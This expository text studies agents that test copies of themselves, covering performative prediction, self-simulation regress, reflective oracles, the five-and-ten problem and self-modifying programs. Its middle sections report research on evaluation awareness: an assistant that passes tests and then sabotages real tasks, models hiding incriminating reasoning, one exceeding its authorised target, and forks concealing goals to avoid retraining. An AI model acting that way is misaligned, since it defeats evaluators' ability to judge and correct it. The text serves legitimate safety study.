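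Demski and Garrabrant ask whether such a robot should reason as if its decision controlled both bodies. They mention the idea that an agent fully controls its exact copies and that its control drops off sharply for agents that merely resemble it, but they don't know how to make this precise. The engineer faces a practical version of the question when deciding whether the other agents in the simulation should get the edit too. If a company updates all its robots overnight, the engineer should edit every copy in the simulation. It is less clear whether to edit a competitor's robot that learned from much the same data.

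### What the simulator would have to contain

To capture these effects, a simulator needs access to the agent's policy as well as its actions. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, studies environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done. For the milk program, the simulator would need a model of how the dairy forms its opinion of a buyer, including how many refusals that takes and whether the dairy talks to suppliers of other shops that use the same program. The shop's records contain little about this, because the dairy has dealt with only one policy. If the dairy could buy the program and run it to find the highest price it accepts, the simulated dairy would have to run the program too.

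Garrabrant, in the comments under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), describes an agent that can simulate the worlds in which its source of randomness turned out differently. The agent could explore only in those simulated worlds and almost never in the real one, so it would learn about dangerous actions without the danger. But this gives good results only if the environment does not also learn from the other worlds. Otherwise it could punish or reward the agent in one world for what it does in another. For example, an interviewer who can read the sandbox's logs might turn down a candidate whose copies stole things there, even if the candidate never meant to steal anything.

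### Models that change their own data

In machine learning, *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a statistical theory of part of this problem, the case where predictions influence the outcomes they predict. For example, if a bank's model forecasts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying it. The bank wants a model with a low average error on its own data, D(θ). If it tests a variant on records from the incumbent, it measures the variant's error on D(incumbent) instead. These two errors can rank models differently even when the bank has unlimited records.

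Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same mathematics can describe a bank with two equally large groups of applicants. The model forecasts that applicants repay with probability 0.5 + θ in the first group and 0.5 − θ in the second. Higher forecasts bring lower interest rates, which make repayment more likely, so suppose the true probabilities are 0.5 + (0.2 + 0.2θ) and 0.5 − (0.2 + 0.2θ). The bank scores models by their mean squared error.

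| | Incumbent, θ = 0.25 | Variant, θ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for the two groups | 75% and 25% | 83% and 17% |
| Error on the incumbent's records | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| True repayment rates once deployed | 75% and 25% | 77% and 23% |
| Error once deployed | 0.188 | 0.183 |

On the incumbent's records the variant looks worse, so the bank rejects it. In use it would have done better. Its forecasts are too extreme, but they push the two groups further apart and so make repayment easier to predict. (This is good for the forecasting score and bad for applicants in the second group.)

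Retraining doesn't find the better model either. If the bank starts at θ = 0.2 and refits to the latest records each year, θ moves to 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data it produces. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms that learn while in use converges to stability, however the data respond to the model. An agent that keeps learning from its own results may therefore stop where every alternative looks worse on its data, even though some would earn more if deployed.

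How much this matters depends on how strongly the world responds to the agent. In the bank example, the stable model and the best model are the same if forecasts have no effect on repayment. Perdomo and colleagues show that, more generally, the two are close under certain conditions on the error measure and on how sharply the data change with the model. A program that sorts photographs on someone's laptop hardly changes which photographs people take. The response matters more for pricing and lending programs, and for any agent that negotiates.

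### When the copy can tell that it is a test

Demski and Garrabrant explain that epsilon-exploration has to be unpredictable to the agent. An agent that knew it was not about to explore could treat this as a separate case, where the results of its exploration need not apply. They suggest that whenever an agent becomes too sure of its next action, it should take a different one.

A simulated copy may be able to work out from its own behaviour that it is in a simulation. In the comments on *Decision Theory*, one reader considers a copy that finds itself taking an action the original would take with negligible probability. The copy can conclude that it must be in a counterfactual simulation.

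If the engineer wants to learn what happens after an order of 60 crates, the copy can know that the order is a trial, because the simulated customers buy the same amount of milk either way. But if the engineer wants to learn how often the copy would place such an order in the shop, the result depends partly on where the copy believes it is.

A copy can adapt to tests without understanding them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) describes an experiment with self-replicating digital organisms. The researchers wanted to avoid fast replicators, so they checked the replication rate during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others.

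Kovařík and colleagues then model a copy that adapts deliberately. A company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests. If it never catches the assistant writing insecure code, it uses the assistant for 10,000 real tasks. The company initially considers the assistant equally likely to be aligned, in which case it aims to write secure code, or misaligned, in which case it wants to sabotage the code it writes for real use. If a misaligned assistant sabotaged 1% of its tasks in all circumstances, its chance of passing every test would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A clean record would then be strong evidence that the assistant is aligned.

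If a misaligned assistant can recognise every test, it can pass them all and then sabotage every real task. It would have the same clean test record as an aligned assistant, so the tests would give the company no information about which kind it has.

Suppose instead that the assistant can't distinguish tests from real tasks, even by remembering earlier ones. It then has to sabotage both with the same probability p. If it gains 1 from each real task it sabotages and nothing otherwise, it maximises

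(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ · 10,000p,

and the best p is 1/1,001. With this strategy it has a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if it passes it sabotages about 10 real tasks. The tests catch most misaligned assistants and also restrain the ones they miss.

This benefit can disappear if the assistant occasionally sees a clue that could appear only in real use, a case Kovařík and colleagues also analyse. With the numbers above, one such clue in every 1,000 real tasks is enough. The assistant's best strategy is then to comply unless it sees the clue, so it passes every test and still sabotages about 10 real tasks. Running more tests doesn't help, because none of them contains the clue.

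*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tested agent also has to forget whether it has acted in a simulation before. This condition is hard to meet for an agent that tests itself. Deleting a fork after its trial erases the fork's memory, but an agent that studies its copies' results to improve also learns what its sandbox looks like, and later copies inherit that knowledge. Language models can pick up similar knowledge from their training data, which includes much of the internet, where people publish and discuss tests.

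### How often language models notice

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to distinguish evaluation from deployment. It describes an earlier benchmark that measured this ability in nine leading models, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline. This method shows that a model can recognise a test when asked, but as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes, it doesn't show whether the model recognised the test while doing the task.

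To estimate how often a model notices that it is being tested, researchers often search its written reasoning for remarks that it may be in a test. The count is only a lower bound, because a model may notice a test without writing so, and outside researchers see only part of most models' reasoning (*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, 2026).

Models also make such remarks in real use, so the raw count needs a baseline. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the rate in safety tests with the rate in deployment traffic. The two rates were similar for Beam, except in one test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). This suggests that the tests did not seem unusually artificial to the model. However, the report cautions that a model may be aware of a test without remarking on it.

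*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six models with publicly available parameters. For every model, the classifier separated test prompts from deployment prompts with a score above 0.7 at the best layer, on the same scale as before. This shows that the distinction is present in the activations, but a model need not act on it.

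#### Whether noticing changes what they do

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a difference of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests, depending on whether they thought they were being observed. It also cites a study that found openly expressed awareness had little effect on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

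Experiments that change a model's awareness of being evaluated while keeping the task the same are more informative than correlations. Researchers can do this by steering, which means adjusting the model's internal activations while it runs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering the model towards deployment made it add type hints less often. Because the researchers had trained the model to behave this way, they knew it should leave out type hints when unaware of an evaluation.

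For ordinary models, nobody knows the right answer in advance. When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from expressing awareness of being tested, the model became more likely in some cases to take misaligned actions in scenarios built to tempt it. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's similar finding for a later model. Suppressing that model's internal representations of being in a test modestly increased its cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, with limited effects elsewhere.

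Anthropic concluded that the model might take part in misuse more often in real use than the tests suggested. It also offered another possible explanation, that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises suspicious requests, including real ones. In that case, steering removed a safeguard that the deployed model has. Zvi comments that this should not be hard to test. Until someone does, it is unclear whether the steered model's behaviour is a better guide to deployment than the unsteered model's.

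#### A perfect score that is hard to interpret

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did so 0% of the time. However, the news site Transformer reported that Astra remarked on being in a test much more often than its predecessor. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

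The model's written reasoning can't settle whether a tested copy will fare as the deployed agent would. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI later added to the card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

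A good test result can be much weaker evidence if the copy knows it is being tested. Suppose a copy behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in deployment. If it never recognises a test, an evaluator who sees no failures in 1,000 tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate in deployment is below 0.3%. If it recognises nine tests in ten, only about 100 tests count, and the limit rises to 3%. If it recognises all of them, the evaluator can't set a limit. The evaluator usually doesn't know what share of the tests the copy recognised, and so can't tell which limit applies.

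Failures are easier to interpret, because a copy that breaks into a server in a sandbox has shown that it can do so, whatever it believed at the time. Developers can also build tests from real work, which gives the copy fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests cover only the kinds of task people have already given to earlier models.

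### Why a copy might behave representatively anyway

The reader who imagined a copy discovering that it was in a counterfactual simulation saw no problem, and thought the copy should carry on as before to help the version of itself running the simulation. If the milk program tests a fork of itself and both care only about the shop's profit, the fork gains nothing by hiding a weakness, because the original would then adopt a worse rule and the shop would lose money.

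This reply works for some agents, but sharing the original's goals is not enough to make a copy honest. In Kovařík and colleagues' model, the tested and deployed assistants have exactly the same goals. The tested one complies so that the deployed one can carry out the sabotage. It misleads the company because the company has different goals and acts on the result. The fork of the milk program has reason to be honest because the program itself will use the result, whereas a fork that expects its developers to retrain it away from its goals has a reason to hide them.

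The fork must also have the same goal as the original program. If the program aims to increase the shop's profit, its fork has the same aim. If it aims to increase its own reward, the fork inherits the same instruction, but "its own" now refers to the fork. The fork will then do whatever scores well in the sandbox, including exploiting a simulator fault that it knows the real shop doesn't have.

Edited variants are a harder case than forks. Suppose an edit to the program's learning procedure produces a variant that gradually comes to care about sales volume instead of profit. The variant then has a reason to look profitable until the program adopts it. An agent comparing ways of learning has to test variants with edited learning procedures, and it can't assume that they share its goals, because a change in goals is one of the things the test should detect.

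Even a copy that tries to act as it would in the real shop has to know what it would do there. A program with an explicit ordering rule can apply that rule wherever it is running. A language model has no such rule, so it has to rely on a prediction of its own behaviour, which may be wrong.

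## Whether an agent can simulate itself without endless regress

A program could find out what it would do in some situation by running a copy of itself in a simulation of that situation. This causes an endless regress when the copy faces the same decision as the original. If the milk program decides how much to order by running copies of itself, each copy will also run copies before it orders, and those copies will do the same. No copy ever places an order, so the original never gets a result.

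Whether endless regress is a problem depends on whether the agent needs to contain its own source code, run a copy of itself, or predict its own output before producing it. These abilities have different limits, though people often treat them as one. A program can always contain its own source code, but it can run itself only for a limited number of steps, and it can't in general predict its own output.

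### Containing one's own source code

It may seem that no program could contain its complete text, because the text would have to include a copy of the text, which would have to include another copy. The way around this is to use one piece of text twice, as in this instruction:

> Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

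Anyone who follows the instruction prints the instruction. The first copy is the command, and the second is the text that the command applies to. Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compares quines to a self-reproducing machine that John von Neumann designed in the late 1940s. The machine carries a description of itself on a tape. It copies the tape without interpreting it, follows the description to build a new machine, and gives that machine the copy.

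Kleene's second recursion theorem (1938) extends the trick to anything a program can do with a text. For every computable function f that turns one program into another, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). If f turns a program x into a program that counts the characters in x, then e counts its own characters. In effect, a programmer can write "let x be my own source code" as a line in any program. According to *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013), Kleene's proof in essence constructs a self-reproducing program.

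However, the code is only part of a running agent. *Embedded Agency* points out that a fully detailed self-model would be as big as the agent, so the agent can't contain one. A quine avoids this problem for its code because it can regenerate the whole text from a part of it. But if the milk program has filled its memory with sales records, it has no room for a second copy of them and needs more hardware, which is what a fork uses.

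Some AI systems may not have access to their own code. Zhang and colleagues find no established evidence that deployed language models can read their own weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour. The weights are also orders of magnitude larger than the text a model can take in at once.

### Running a copy of oneself

A program that has its own source code can pass it to a simulator, which runs any program step by step. Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates itself for at most T steps. They require T to be finite because a simulation without a limit might never end.

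The limit stops the regress, but it also stops the copy before it has decided anything. Suppose simulating one step takes 10 steps, and T is 1,000. The original then needs 10,000 steps to simulate the first 1,000 steps of its copy. In those 1,000 steps, the copy simulates 100 steps of its own copy, which simulates 10 steps of the next. The copy would need 10,000 steps to finish its simulation and then more to make a decision, so the original simulates less than a tenth of its own process. A faster simulator would cover more of the process, but the original can never simulate all of it as long as each simulated step takes at least one real step.

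Most of the trials in earlier sections avoid endless regress because the copy doesn't run trials of its own. When the milk program tests a new rule on a simulated year, for example, the copy only orders milk. But an agent's algorithm also includes how it tests and adopts changes, so to evaluate the whole algorithm, the agent has to run copies that run their own copies.

### Predicting one's own output

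A hypothetical program called Predict reads the source code of any ordering program and predicts whether it will order 40 crates or 60. An engineer could write a milk program that gives its own source code to Predict, then orders 60 if Predict outputs 40, and 40 if Predict outputs 60. Predict is wrong about this program whichever number it outputs. Alan Turing used this kind of argument, called a diagonal argument, to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

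The argument rules out only a method that works for every program. A program that always orders 40 crates can correctly predict that it will order 40. A program that always does what Predict says can also predict itself, but either answer would come true, so Predict's answer determines the order. *Embedded Agency* notes that a predictor can control an agent in this way by telling it the prediction.

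*A Turing test for free will* (2013) adds a time limit. Any general method for predicting what a time-limited decision-maker will decide must sometimes take longer than the decision-maker does. If the method were always faster, a decision-maker could run it on itself and still have time to do the opposite of what it predicted. Seth Lloyd, whose argument is quoted in *Free agency and determinism* (2021), concludes that nobody can in general know their own decision without going through a process at least as involved as making it. He thinks this is why most people believe they have free will.

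The limit doesn't apply to predictions by others. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) argues that such arguments don't rule out Alice predicting Bob, as long as she keeps the prediction in a sealed envelope until he has acted. An engineer can easily predict the milk program's decision by running a fork of it with the same inputs on a computer that is twice as fast, because the fork reaches the same decision in half the time. But if the original sees the prediction before deciding, it has received an input that the fork did not, and it may decide differently.

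### Ways to stop the regress

The regress also arises between different agents. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers two programs that play a game and know each other's source code. Each could try to predict the other by running its code, but if both do, neither ever finishes.

#### Limiting the depth or the budget

One remedy is to limit the number of levels. If every copy tests k variants and there are d levels, the innermost level alone takes k^d runs. With 10 variants and 5 levels, that is 100,000 runs, or about 28 hours at one second each. With 10 levels, it is 10 billion runs, which would take more than 300 years. The copies also differ from the original, because an agent that looks five levels deep runs copies that look four levels deep, and the innermost copies test nothing.

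Storing results can make this take much less computation. If the milk program plans five days of orders, with 10 possible orders a day, it has 100,000 sequences to try. But if there are only 50 possible stock levels, it can start from the last day and work backwards, finding the best order for each stock level on each day. This takes 5 × 50 × 10 = 2,500 simulated days. Storing results helps little when the agent compares ways of learning, because a copy's situation then includes everything it has learned, and two copies are rarely in the same situation.

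Another remedy is to give each copy a share of its parent's computing time. Suppose an agent has an hour, keeps half of it for its own reasoning, and splits the rest among 10 copies. Each copy gets 3 minutes, each of their copies gets 9 seconds, and the next level gets less than half a second. The total never exceeds the hour, and the regress ends when a copy no longer has enough time to start another. But each copy has only a twentieth of its parent's time to think. This is harmless if extra time barely changes the agent's decisions. Otherwise, a plan that needs careful decisions later on will look worse than it is.

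#### Giving the inner copies a simpler rule

The remedy that needs the least computation is to have the inner copy follow a fixed rule without testing any actions, which takes only k runs. With an exact simulator, an agent that tests each action this way does at least as well as the rule, because the rule's own action is among those it tests. The agent may still fall far short of what it could achieve.

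Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe a game in which an agent can choose badly if the copies it simulates pick at random. A player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. After a first diamond, the random copies win only a quarter of the time, because they must pick two more diamonds by chance. The agent therefore picks a heart and wins half the time, which is better than the 3/8 chance it would have by picking at random in every round. But if it had picked a diamond, it would have run new simulations before each later round, found that only diamonds could win, and won for certain.

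Douglas and colleagues study models that learn to predict other agents' moves and then act by predicting what a winner would do. Among random players who win this game, two thirds started with a heart, so a perfect predictor of those players starts with a heart two thirds of the time. The model acts as if a less competent player were going to make its later moves, which Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the data perfectly.

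Retraining the model on its own winning games does help. After a first diamond, the model always continues with diamonds, so each retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1 and 4:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in tasks with finitely many states, actions and steps, this process converges to an optimal policy if the model initially gives every action some probability. They also trained a small model on noughts and crosses, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Two rounds of retraining raised its average score against a random opponent from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first. They have not shown the same for full-scale language models.

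An agent that simulates itself could use the same approach, replacing the inner rule with its own latest behaviour and testing again. Each repetition makes the inner copy more like the outer agent, but the guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many repetitions.

#### Reflective oracles

In all these remedies, the inner agent is a cruder version of the outer one. Fallenstein and colleagues remove this difference by assuming a reflective oracle, which no ordinary computer could provide. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program can't answer for itself. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can use the same oracle. An oracle that determines only which ordinary programs stop would not help here, because it can't in general predict programs that use it.

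Each question has the form "Is the probability that program M returns 1 greater than p?" The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The diagonal argument fails because the oracle can answer at random. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will return 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 0.5, the oracle would always have to answer yes, which would make 1 − x equal to 0. If 1 − x were below 0.5, the oracle would always have to answer no, which would make 1 − x equal to 1. The only consistent value is therefore x = 0.5. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) finds the same value for its version of this program.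 The program still does the opposite of what the oracle answers, but the oracle only has to be right about the probability.

An agent with such an oracle can choose between two actions, 0 and 1, without running any copies. Let u(0) and u(1) be the expected value of each action, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a program that would return 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2,

and asks whether this exceeds one half, which it does exactly when action 1 is better. The agent makes one query and stops, so other agents can safely reason about it in the same way. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium against each other, meaning that none of them could do better by changing only its own strategy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) likewise gives all players the same reflective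 oracle so that they can reason about each other's strategies without a regress.

Reflective oracles exist as mathematical objects. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) notes that some of them are limit computable, which means that a program can output a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, but there may be no way to tell how close the latest guess is. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to find suitable answers to a finite set of questions about programs by solving a game, provided that the programs ask the oracle only questions from that set, and only a limited number of times. With 10 questions and at most 3 oracle calls per program, the game has 70 players.

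The inner agents here are as capable as the outer one, but all of them are unlike any real program. They need unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs, which *Embedded Agency* counts as a major limitation. The milk program has neither that power nor that knowledge, so it will have to use one of the cruder remedies.

### The five-and-ten problem

Even without a regress, an agent that knows its own code can be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. *Embedded Agency* analyses a version in which the agent knows its own source code and the universe's, and its payoff is the amount it takes.

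The agent searches for a proof of any statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y," where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. If a long search finds nothing, it takes the $10. It seems that it should find nothing, since the $10 is plainly worth more. But consider the following statement, P:

*If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0.*

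The agent can prove P with the help of Löb's theorem. Löb showed that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true," it can prove P itself. The agent's reasoning runs as follows:

1. Assume that P is provable.
2. Then the agent will find the proof if it searches for long enough, and will take the $5, because $5 is more than $0.
3. The universe pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
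4. The agent doesn't take the $10. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.

By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "If P is provable, then P is true," then it can prove P. The proof uses the same kind of self-reference as a quine. Let S be the sentence "If S is provable, then P is true." Suppose S is provable. The system can then also prove that S is provable, since checking a proof is mechanical, and the two together give it a proof of P. By the theorem's assumption, P is then true. So if S is provable, P is true, which is S itself. This argument can be carried out within the system, so the system can prove S, and therefore P.

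*Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof, although none of its steps is wrong. P is true, because the agent does take the $5. Thinking longer doesn't help, because there is no mistake for the agent to find.

The obvious fixes don't work reliably. For example, an agent could look for short proofs first and act on the first one that compares the two bills. In this simple universe it would take the $10, because "if I take the $10, I get $10" has a very short proof. But if the universe is harder to predict, that proof gets longer while the spurious proof stays about the same length, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

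Being slightly unsure of what it will do is not enough for the agent either. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly because it would then be malfunctioning. If it goes left for this reason, it has learned nothing about the path on the right.

### A copy that has to take the $10

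A software agent seems able to solve this problem simply by forking itself, editing the fork to take the $10, and running it in an identical room. The fork gets $10, so the agent has now observed the result of taking the $10. Before the test, it had only a conditional that was true because its condition was false. The test doesn't start a regress, because the fork has no decision to make and so has no reason to run copies.

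But the observation doesn't contradict P, because P is about what the agent gets, and the edited fork is a different program. An agent that still acts on proofs can see its fork get $10, prove P as before, and take the $5. The test is useful only if the agent replaces its decision rule with one that treats the fork's result as an estimate of what the agent itself would get.

To use that rule, the agent must judge that the edit affects the payoff only through the choice of bill. This judgment is clearly right in the five-and-ten problem, because the payoff is just the value of the bill taken. It would be wrong if the edit damaged the fork as the cosmic ray damages the circuits, or if someone in the room paid according to the agent's source code, as in the Newcomb-like cases of the last section. Running more forks wouldn't show whether the judgment is right, because all of them would carry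 the edit.

Fallenstein and colleagues describe agents that depend on a similar judgement. They assume that each agent has a model of what would happen if something replaced the output signal of its decision-making component with a 0 or a 1. The agent uses the oracle to find which action has the higher expected value according to this model, but the oracle doesn't check whether the model is right.

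Another proposal is for agents to treat copies of themselves as external agents and predict them the same way they predict others. This would explain why people can easily think about actions they know they won't take. A cook who knows she will never touch a hot stove can still predict in detail what would happen if she did, and that prediction is why she keeps her hand away. The proposal also covers future selves. Someone setting an alarm clock estimates how sleepy she will be in the morning, much as she would for a guest.

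If an agent views its copy from outside, the copy taking the $10 is no more contradictory than a stranger taking it. But the proposal doesn't explain how an agent comes to see something as external, as its author admits. It also doesn't specify which facts about the stranger apply to the agent. And the regress returns if the agent imagines the copy reasoning about the agent.

### Agents that predict themselves

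*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines agents with self-prediction built in from the start. Their hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself. Such an agent predicts its own actions along with its observations and updates both predictions as it learns. Its choice can therefore be evidence about what similar agents will do, so it can cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma.

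The main guarantees depend on a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent must from the start give some probability to the universe it actually lives in, including its own behaviour there. If it does, its predictions converge to the true probabilities, even when the future is unlike the past. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to meet this condition for an agent that considers every computable universe. Their result doesn't conflict with the diagonal argument, because the agent predicts probabilities and relies on an oracle that no real program has.

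The framework doesn't remove the single-trajectory limit. An agent's expectations about an action it has always rejected must still come from its initial beliefs and from whatever it has seen happen to similar agents.

An agent can also go wrong by treating its own actions as evidence. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that learns from the trades of an expert who knows in advance whether a stock will rise. The expert buys before a rise and sells before a fall, so every trade makes a profit. The model lacks the expert's information and trades at random, but it still expects a profit each time, as though its purchase showed that the price would rise. In an experiment with a simulated padlock whose code only the experts knew, retraining a model on its own attempts cut this error from 1.39 to 0.18 on the researchers' measure. The model was hardly better at opening the padlock, but it was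 much less likely to believe wrongly that it had opened it.

Evidence on how well language models predict themselves is mixed. According to Zhang and colleagues' review, Binder and colleagues found in 2025 that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it. This suggests that the first model had some information about itself that its past behaviour didn't reveal. Song and colleagues tested 21 models in the same year and found that each model's judgements about language matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of similar models.

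Zhang and colleagues propose an introspection threshold, conjecturing that a system can keep modifying itself without outside help only if it starts out able to recover its own description, simulate itself, evaluate the result and rewrite itself. They prove part of this for an idealised class of programs. A program of this kind can reach any other program through a series of rewrites. Conversely, a finite, self-contained program that can completely direct its own modification must contain a description of itself.

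Neither result shows that the rewrites make the program better. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement, so Zhang and colleagues judge only what the program does within the T simulated steps. They also assume that the evaluation and rewriting procedures always finish. A program that doesn't have to be self-contained can improve without simulating itself. Evolution improves organisms without any of them simulating itself, because the environment evaluates them, and the milk program could likewise rely on its shop. If it simulated itself instead, it would still need a simulator of the shop's customers, which its own source code doesn't provide.

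## How much evidence justifies adopting a variant

The strictest standard for adopting a variant is a mathematical proof that it is better. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that rewrites itself only on this basis. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, such as the milk program's ordering and learning routines, and a routine that searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, its rewards, and whatever the programmer knows about the environment. It works through possible rewrites together with possible proofs about them, and the machine adopts a rewrite once it has proved that

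expected future reward if it switches now > expected future reward if it doesn't switch now.

A machine that doesn't switch keeps searching, so the value of not switching already includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber therefore describes a rewrite that passes this test as globally optimal. The proof also covers later changes, because the reward after the switch depends on how the new version will rewrite itself.

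The theorem compares two states of the machine that differ only in the bit of memory that determines whether it switches. This seems to avoid the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, which relies on an "if" statement about an action the agent never takes.

Schmidhuber points out that a general reinforcement learner can't simply test a behaviour, because a complete test would use up its whole life. A Gödel machine would avoid this single-trajectory limit by relying on proof, which takes only computing time.

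Some of these proofs are easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a routine that the machine will use for years, the time saved clearly exceeds the time needed to install it. But to prove that the milk program should predict demand from the last 10 days instead of its whole history, the machine would need axioms about how demand will change, and nobody has those. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that some real improvements have no proof, and a machine with limited time will miss others because their proofs are too long.

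### An error budget for a lifetime of changes

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with a statistical test in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, which they have since revised. They agree with Schmidhuber that formal proofs can handle uncertainty in principle, but they think the necessary model and proof are hard to obtain in practice for a complex learning system.

Let U be a version's average score, between 0 and 1, on tasks drawn from a fixed distribution. At its k-th attempt to change itself, the agent compares a variant with the incumbent. The variant's true gain is

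μ_k = U(variant) − U(incumbent),

and the null hypothesis is that μ_k ≤ 0. The agent adopts the variant only if a test rejects this hypothesis. It makes a mistake if it adopts a variant whose true gain is zero or negative.

A separate 5% risk for each test is too generous for an agent that keeps trying. If it tests 100 useless variants, it has a 99.4% chance of adopting at least one. Wu and colleagues therefore set a total risk δ for the agent's whole life and divide it among the attempts. One way is to give attempt k the level

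α_k = δ / [k(k+1)].

The fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so the budget covers any number of attempts. With δ = 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%.

Their theorem is that the agent then has a probability of at most δ of ever adopting a variant that isn't an improvement. This follows because the probability of adopting such a variant at attempt k is at most α_k. The probability of doing so at least once is therefore at most the sum of the α_k, which is at most δ.

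The attempts don't have to be independent, so the agent can design each variant using everything it learned from earlier ones. But it has to fix the variant and the test before it draws fresh tasks, and subtract α_k from the budget before it sees any results. An abandoned attempt still counts, because otherwise the agent could restart whenever the early results looked bad.

If nothing else about the agent changes and U stays the same, then with probability at least 1 − δ its score never falls. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the score will rise, since an agent that rejects every variant also satisfies it. Nor does it limit how harmful a mistake can be. If the tasks come from a simulator, the theorem covers only scores in that simulator, so the simulator's errors can still cause an optimizer's curse.

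The certificate is also narrower than Schmidhuber's proof, because it compares only the scores of the two programs, not the later consequences of running each one. Suppose a variant of the milk program places slightly better orders but deletes its sales records to save time. It would pass the test, but the program would then have nothing to learn from. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case of this kind, in which an agent makes one successful change and afterwards can no longer generate any change that meets the standard.

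### How many tests a small gain takes

In the simplest version of the test, the agent runs both versions on each of n tasks and subtracts the incumbent's score from the variant's. It adopts the variant if the average difference exceeds √(2 ln(1/α)/n), a margin that allows for luck in the variant's favour. The variant can also be unlucky. With probability at least 1 − β, the average falls short of the true gain μ by no more than √(2 ln(1/β)/n). The variant therefore passes with at least this probability if μ is larger than both margins together, which means that

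n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

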